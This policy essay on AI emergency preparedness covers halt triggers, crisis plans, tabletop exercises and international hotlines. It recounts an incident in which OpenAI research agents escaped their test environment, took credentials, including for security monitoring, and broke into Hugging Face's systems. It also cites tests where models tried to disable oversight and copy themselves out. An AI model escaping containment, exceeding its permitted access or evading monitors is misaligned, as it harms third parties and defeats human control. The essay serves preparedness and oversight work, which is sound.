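Nobody has yet defined the triggers for a halt. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement, not measurement. Aviation law does not define an emergency precisely either, but the FAA could draw on decades of accident investigations. AI officials have much less experience, so they need a list of events that automatically start a short halt. It could include an agent breaking into an outside system, weights leaving the developer's control and a failed shutdown drill. Officials would still need some discretion for unlisted dangers.

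The drills should include a model that tries to resist, because a switch that works on a cooperative model may fail on a resistant one. In a statement supporting the Kill Switch Act, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, said that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers.

Governments could also abuse the power. The government issued the Fable order while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, and Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Even if the security concern was genuine, a rival or an investor could reasonably suspect that the government was acting on a grudge. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who complained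 that the order was not based on formal testing or agreed thresholds.

Requiring a judge's approval before every halt would reduce the risk of abuse, but it could take days that officials do not have. It would be better if an order took effect at once and lapsed after, say, 14 days unless an independent panel of judges and technical experts confirmed it. The same triggers should apply to every developer, and the official who gives the order should not run a department negotiating a contract with the company. If this 14-day limit had applied in June, the government would have had to justify the Fable order to the panel or let it lapse.

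A halt also does little about copies already in circulation. R Street argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, which software lacks. This is only partly true of a closed model, which runs in data centres that the developer and its cloud partners control. Once the weights are public or stolen, officials can ask websites to remove them and large cloud companies to refuse to run them, which may stop careless users but not a determined attacker with private computers. For an open-weight model, the halt therefore has to be triggered before publication. Officials should also agree in advance with the cloud companies on how to recognise a forbidden copy and whom to call, at any hour, when they find one.

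## Preparing for the deployment to go wrong

A halt may come after a model has already done harm, and it may not stop every copy, so governments and developers also need a crisis plan. A small team can write one in a few weeks, because most of it is names, phone numbers and decisions about who may do what.

### Five jobs to assign

The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) lists responses that officials should consider before a crisis. They include restricting access to a model, pausing a service or returning it to an earlier version, isolating affected systems, and working with the companies that supply the computing power. Officials need to know who can authorise each response and which essential services would stop working as a result.

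| Job | What to settle beforehand |
|---|---|
| Detecting | Who watches, what they must report, and who takes the report at night |
| Declaring an emergency | One official, and a list of events that require a declaration |
| Leading | One department for each kind of emergency, and when the lead passes to another |
| Contacting the developer and cloud providers | Numbers that someone answers at any hour, and what the caller may ask for or order |
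| Speaking to the public | One spokesperson, a draft first statement and a timetable for updates |

Everyone on the list needs a deputy. If each of the five people answers a call within an hour 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of reaching all five within an hour is only 33%. If each has an equally reachable deputy, the chance of reaching someone for every job is 82%.

The official who declares an emergency should be able to do so before anyone knows the cause. An attack by a criminal using AI and an attack by AI agents acting on their own can look the same for days, as they did in the summer of 2026.

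### A real test in July 2026

During internal tests that month, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step |
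|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent communicating without permission, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and begins repairs, then resumes testing |
| 11 July | The agents start running code on Hugging Face's servers |
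| The following week | Hugging Face detects the intrusion, and discloses it on 16 July |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. OpenAI's own alert came eight days after the break-in began, 22 days after the June alert and at least seven weeks after the first signs in May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' communication or did not grasp what it meant, although another team had seen some of it in May. OpenAI had the information it needed, but nobody had decided who must receive it or what should stop a test.

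The company disclosed its involvement within two days of 19 July. But on 16 July Hugging Face had written that it did not know which model was attacking it, and a victim in that position cannot know which developer to call. A crisis plan could let the victim send a description of the attack to every frontier developer at once, and each developer could agree in advance to check its records within a day.

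Repairs took longer at OpenAI than at Hugging Face. By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the incident to law enforcement, though it was still replacing passwords and assessing the damage. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model that had mainly driven the intrusion, which stopped the model without destroying the evidence (OpenAI, 2026). On 26 August, 38 days after the alert, some of OpenAI's research was still on hold until safeguards improved, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold.

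OpenAI's early account of the wider damage was also incomplete. In late July it described a small number of cases in which its models had used exposed passwords on other services. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September a broader review of training and testing had led the company to notify dozens of outside parties, and that the review was continuing. Officials should treat a developer's first estimate of the damage as a minimum and ask when the next one is due.

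A timetable would also have helped OpenAI with the public. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details, that OpenAI's president had avoided journalists' questions and that the company would not say when its report would appear. OpenAI published updates on 28 and 29 July. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own findings, which gave the public an account from outside the company.

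### What the two companies changed

OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to continue the June test, which they let run because they saw no need to stop it. The company has also written clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

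Thirty minutes is a short time for people, but AI agents can do a lot in it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts about 17,600 recovered agent actions over roughly four and a half days, or about 2.7 a minute. At that pace, agents could take around 80 actions before the pause. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually shut a system down automatically.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in training or testing. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight. Future models may also reveal less in their written reasoning.

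When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own computers. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models only after the incident. A hospital or bank could apply for such access now, or have an open-weight model ready.

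Crisis teams also need a way to talk that does not depend on the affected network. The agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform and, as Sabin reports, for part of OpenAI's security monitoring. Responders who discussed their next step on a compromised platform might have revealed it to the agents. A printed phone list and a few accounts with another provider would give teams a backup and cost almost nothing.

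### The gaps RAND found a year earlier

RAND had identified some of the same weaknesses in July 2025. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied emergencies in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They divided the response into detection, escalation and containment, and looked for what was missing at each stage.

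For detection, they found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Governments and outsiders relied largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Openly available models were even harder to monitor.

Companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge whether an incident called for one.

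Firewalls and other ordinary security tools are essential for containing the AI but may not be enough. Containment may also fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, so saving an hour in detection can help more than saving one later.

Somani and colleagues make recommendations for all three stages. This table sorts the main ones by roughly how long they would take a government or developer that has staff for the work.

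| Stage | Possible within weeks | Likely to take years |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A provisional shared definition and a list of warning signs | Reliable standard tests, and tracking of computing power |
| Escalation | Written rules, a first exercise and a confidential channel for developers' employees | Mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection where the law has neither, and wider international coordination |
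| Containment | Rehearsing the cut-offs that already exist | New containment methods, stronger protection of model weights, and validated safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe |

The middle column would have helped OpenAI in June, since its staff could have spent a week writing a threshold for stopping a test. It would help much less against a model that had already spread to many outside computers, because containing one might require methods nobody has developed.

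### Which countries have a plan

China has gone furthest in writing plans for AI emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. Officials have used this system for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. In February 2025, a new national plan listed AI security risks alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

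China could therefore use existing officials and procedures in an AI emergency. But Zhang and colleagues find that its AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. They want developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures for when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The assessments required before release apply only to services for the public, so a model that a company kept for its own research might escape them.

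The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls for Australia to write its own plan for AI incidents. The Australian government intends to handle them within its existing crisis framework, where the closest category is a cyber incident. That category covers harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would affect none of these. The cyber plan could then put the wrong minister in charge and leave out the AI developers and safety experts who understand the problem.

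The July break-in partly supports this argument. It was clearly a cyber incident, and Hugging Face's security staff made standard repairs such as closing flaws and replacing passwords, although they relied largely on AI to detect and analyse the attack. OpenAI's security team also took sensible steps on 5 July, blocking one route and removing exposed credentials. But the company then resumed the tests without understanding why its agents had behaved as they did, and within days the agents had found a new way out. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges that it first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem and only later recognised the misalignment behind it.

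A government with little time could keep its cyber plan and add two rules, which would take only days to write. An AI expert must join the response whenever an AI agent may be involved, and nobody may restart the model until that expert has explained its behaviour. Emergencies that involve no break-in would still need a separate plan.

In February 2026 The Strategist called China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, though the United States and Britain have parts of one. The response to an AI agent loose in an American hospital network could involve the NSA, the Treasury's clearinghouse, CISA and, if Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary, so officials need to settle in advance who would lead. Britain's AI Security Institute could give ministers expert advice quickly, but a British plan has to specify who would act on it.

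Reporting laws fill part of the gap. Besides the Californian and New York deadlines, Zhang and colleagues describe a voluntary European code under which developers report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. These deadlines get information to a government sooner, but they don't determine what the government does with it. A deadline that starts when a company recognises an incident also would not have shortened OpenAI's weeks-long delay in June.

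### Running a tabletop exercise in two weeks

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would manage a crisis discuss an invented one step by step, without touching any real system. Two organisers can prepare an exercise in two weeks.

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Choose one or two decisions to test, and get the official who would make them to attend |
| 3 to 5 | Write a one-page scenario and six short updates |
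| 6 to 8 | Invite the holders of the five jobs, the developer and a cloud provider, and collect the real contact lists and legal powers |
| 9 | Try the scenario on two colleagues and remove anything confusing |
| 10 | Run the exercise for three hours, then discuss it for one |
| 11 | List each failure, with a person and a date for repairing it |
| 12 to 14 | Make the cheap repairs and call every number on the list |

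Institutions could base most of a scenario on the dates of the July incident. It could open with an alert at a developer, with no visible harm so far. In the second update, a hosting company reports an intruder that it can't identify. The developer then says the intruder might be its model, but it needs two more days to be sure. In the fourth update, a journalist calls. In the fifth, officials learn that switching off the model would also interrupt a hospital's scheduling system. Finally, a second developer reports something similar.

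After each update, participants write down what they would do, who would decide it and under what power. They may use only powers, contracts and phone numbers that already exist. If someone says the government would order the cloud company to cut off the model, the organiser asks which law allows this and who would take the call. The organiser also records how long each decision takes.

Organisers will learn more from an exercise if they split the participants into two groups that can't hear each other than if they hold one large discussion. If one group declares an emergency at the second update and the other waits until the fifth, the criteria for declaring one are too vague. The exercise can also show that two departments both expect to lead, that the only person with the authority to act is unreachable at weekends, or that a developer will not share the evidence a minister needs.

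A discussion cannot show whether a shutdown works or how people perform after two nights without sleep. The organisers should therefore add a technical drill, in which the developer switches off a test copy of the model, and an unannounced call on a Saturday evening. They should also keep the exercise small, because one with ministers and cameras takes months to arrange, and participants will be less willing to admit that they do not know what to do.

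### Companies rehearsing the aftermath

Developers also hold exercises, some of them about politics. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them after a catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely catastrophe was a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

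According to Curi, the planning is mainly about educating members of Congress. Executives believed that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards. An OpenAI spokesperson said that teams discuss a range of scenarios to prepare for them and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi's account and OpenAI's are compatible, since a company can rehearse both the technical response and the hearings that follow.

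Laws passed after a disaster often draw on whatever proposals are ready. It is proper for AI companies to explain the technology to legislators before a crisis, and they know things that Congress needs to learn. But if only the companies have prepared drafts, legislators may adopt rules that suit the companies. An angry Congress could instead pass a sweeping ban that did little about the models people had already downloaded.

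A funder could commission independent drafts now by paying a few lawyers and engineers for two months. The drafts should cover the investigation as well as the rules. After the Hugging Face break-in, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents. A standard order to preserve model weights, activity records and internal messages would let officials make the same request of every company on the first day.

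### Warning other governments

An AI emergency can cross a border within minutes. If an American model broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect an American attack. They would be less likely to retaliate if the US government told them quickly that the model had escaped, what it was doing and how to block it.

In September 2026, the United States proposed a system for such warnings, covering incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Days later, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy,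 2026) notes that the presidents' summit produced no formal AI agreement.

Setting up the channel has taken longer. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether an incident like July's, in which an American company's model attacked another company, would be serious enough to report.

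A hotline between the two governments could still be the international arrangement that is most useful within months. Each side needs duty officers who speak both languages, an agreed form for warnings and a weekly test call. Either government could then send a warning within an hour. The hotline could not prove that the warning was honest, and neither government would be likely to reveal much about its best models. An agreement to slow down AI development would need far more trust than a hotline can provide.

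The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has the opposite weakness, because its members are willing but some of the most important countries and companies are missing. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories could set up a shared contact list and a 24-hour reporting rule within weeks. That might be the quickest way for smaller countries to hear about a problem at OpenAI or Anthropic, though they would need another source for alerts about Google's models.

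On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Even on that schedule, the framework would arrive in November 2027, too late for a deployment expected within months. In the meantime, the UN could ask every member state for the name and phone number of one official who would take a call about an AI emergency, and circulate the list.
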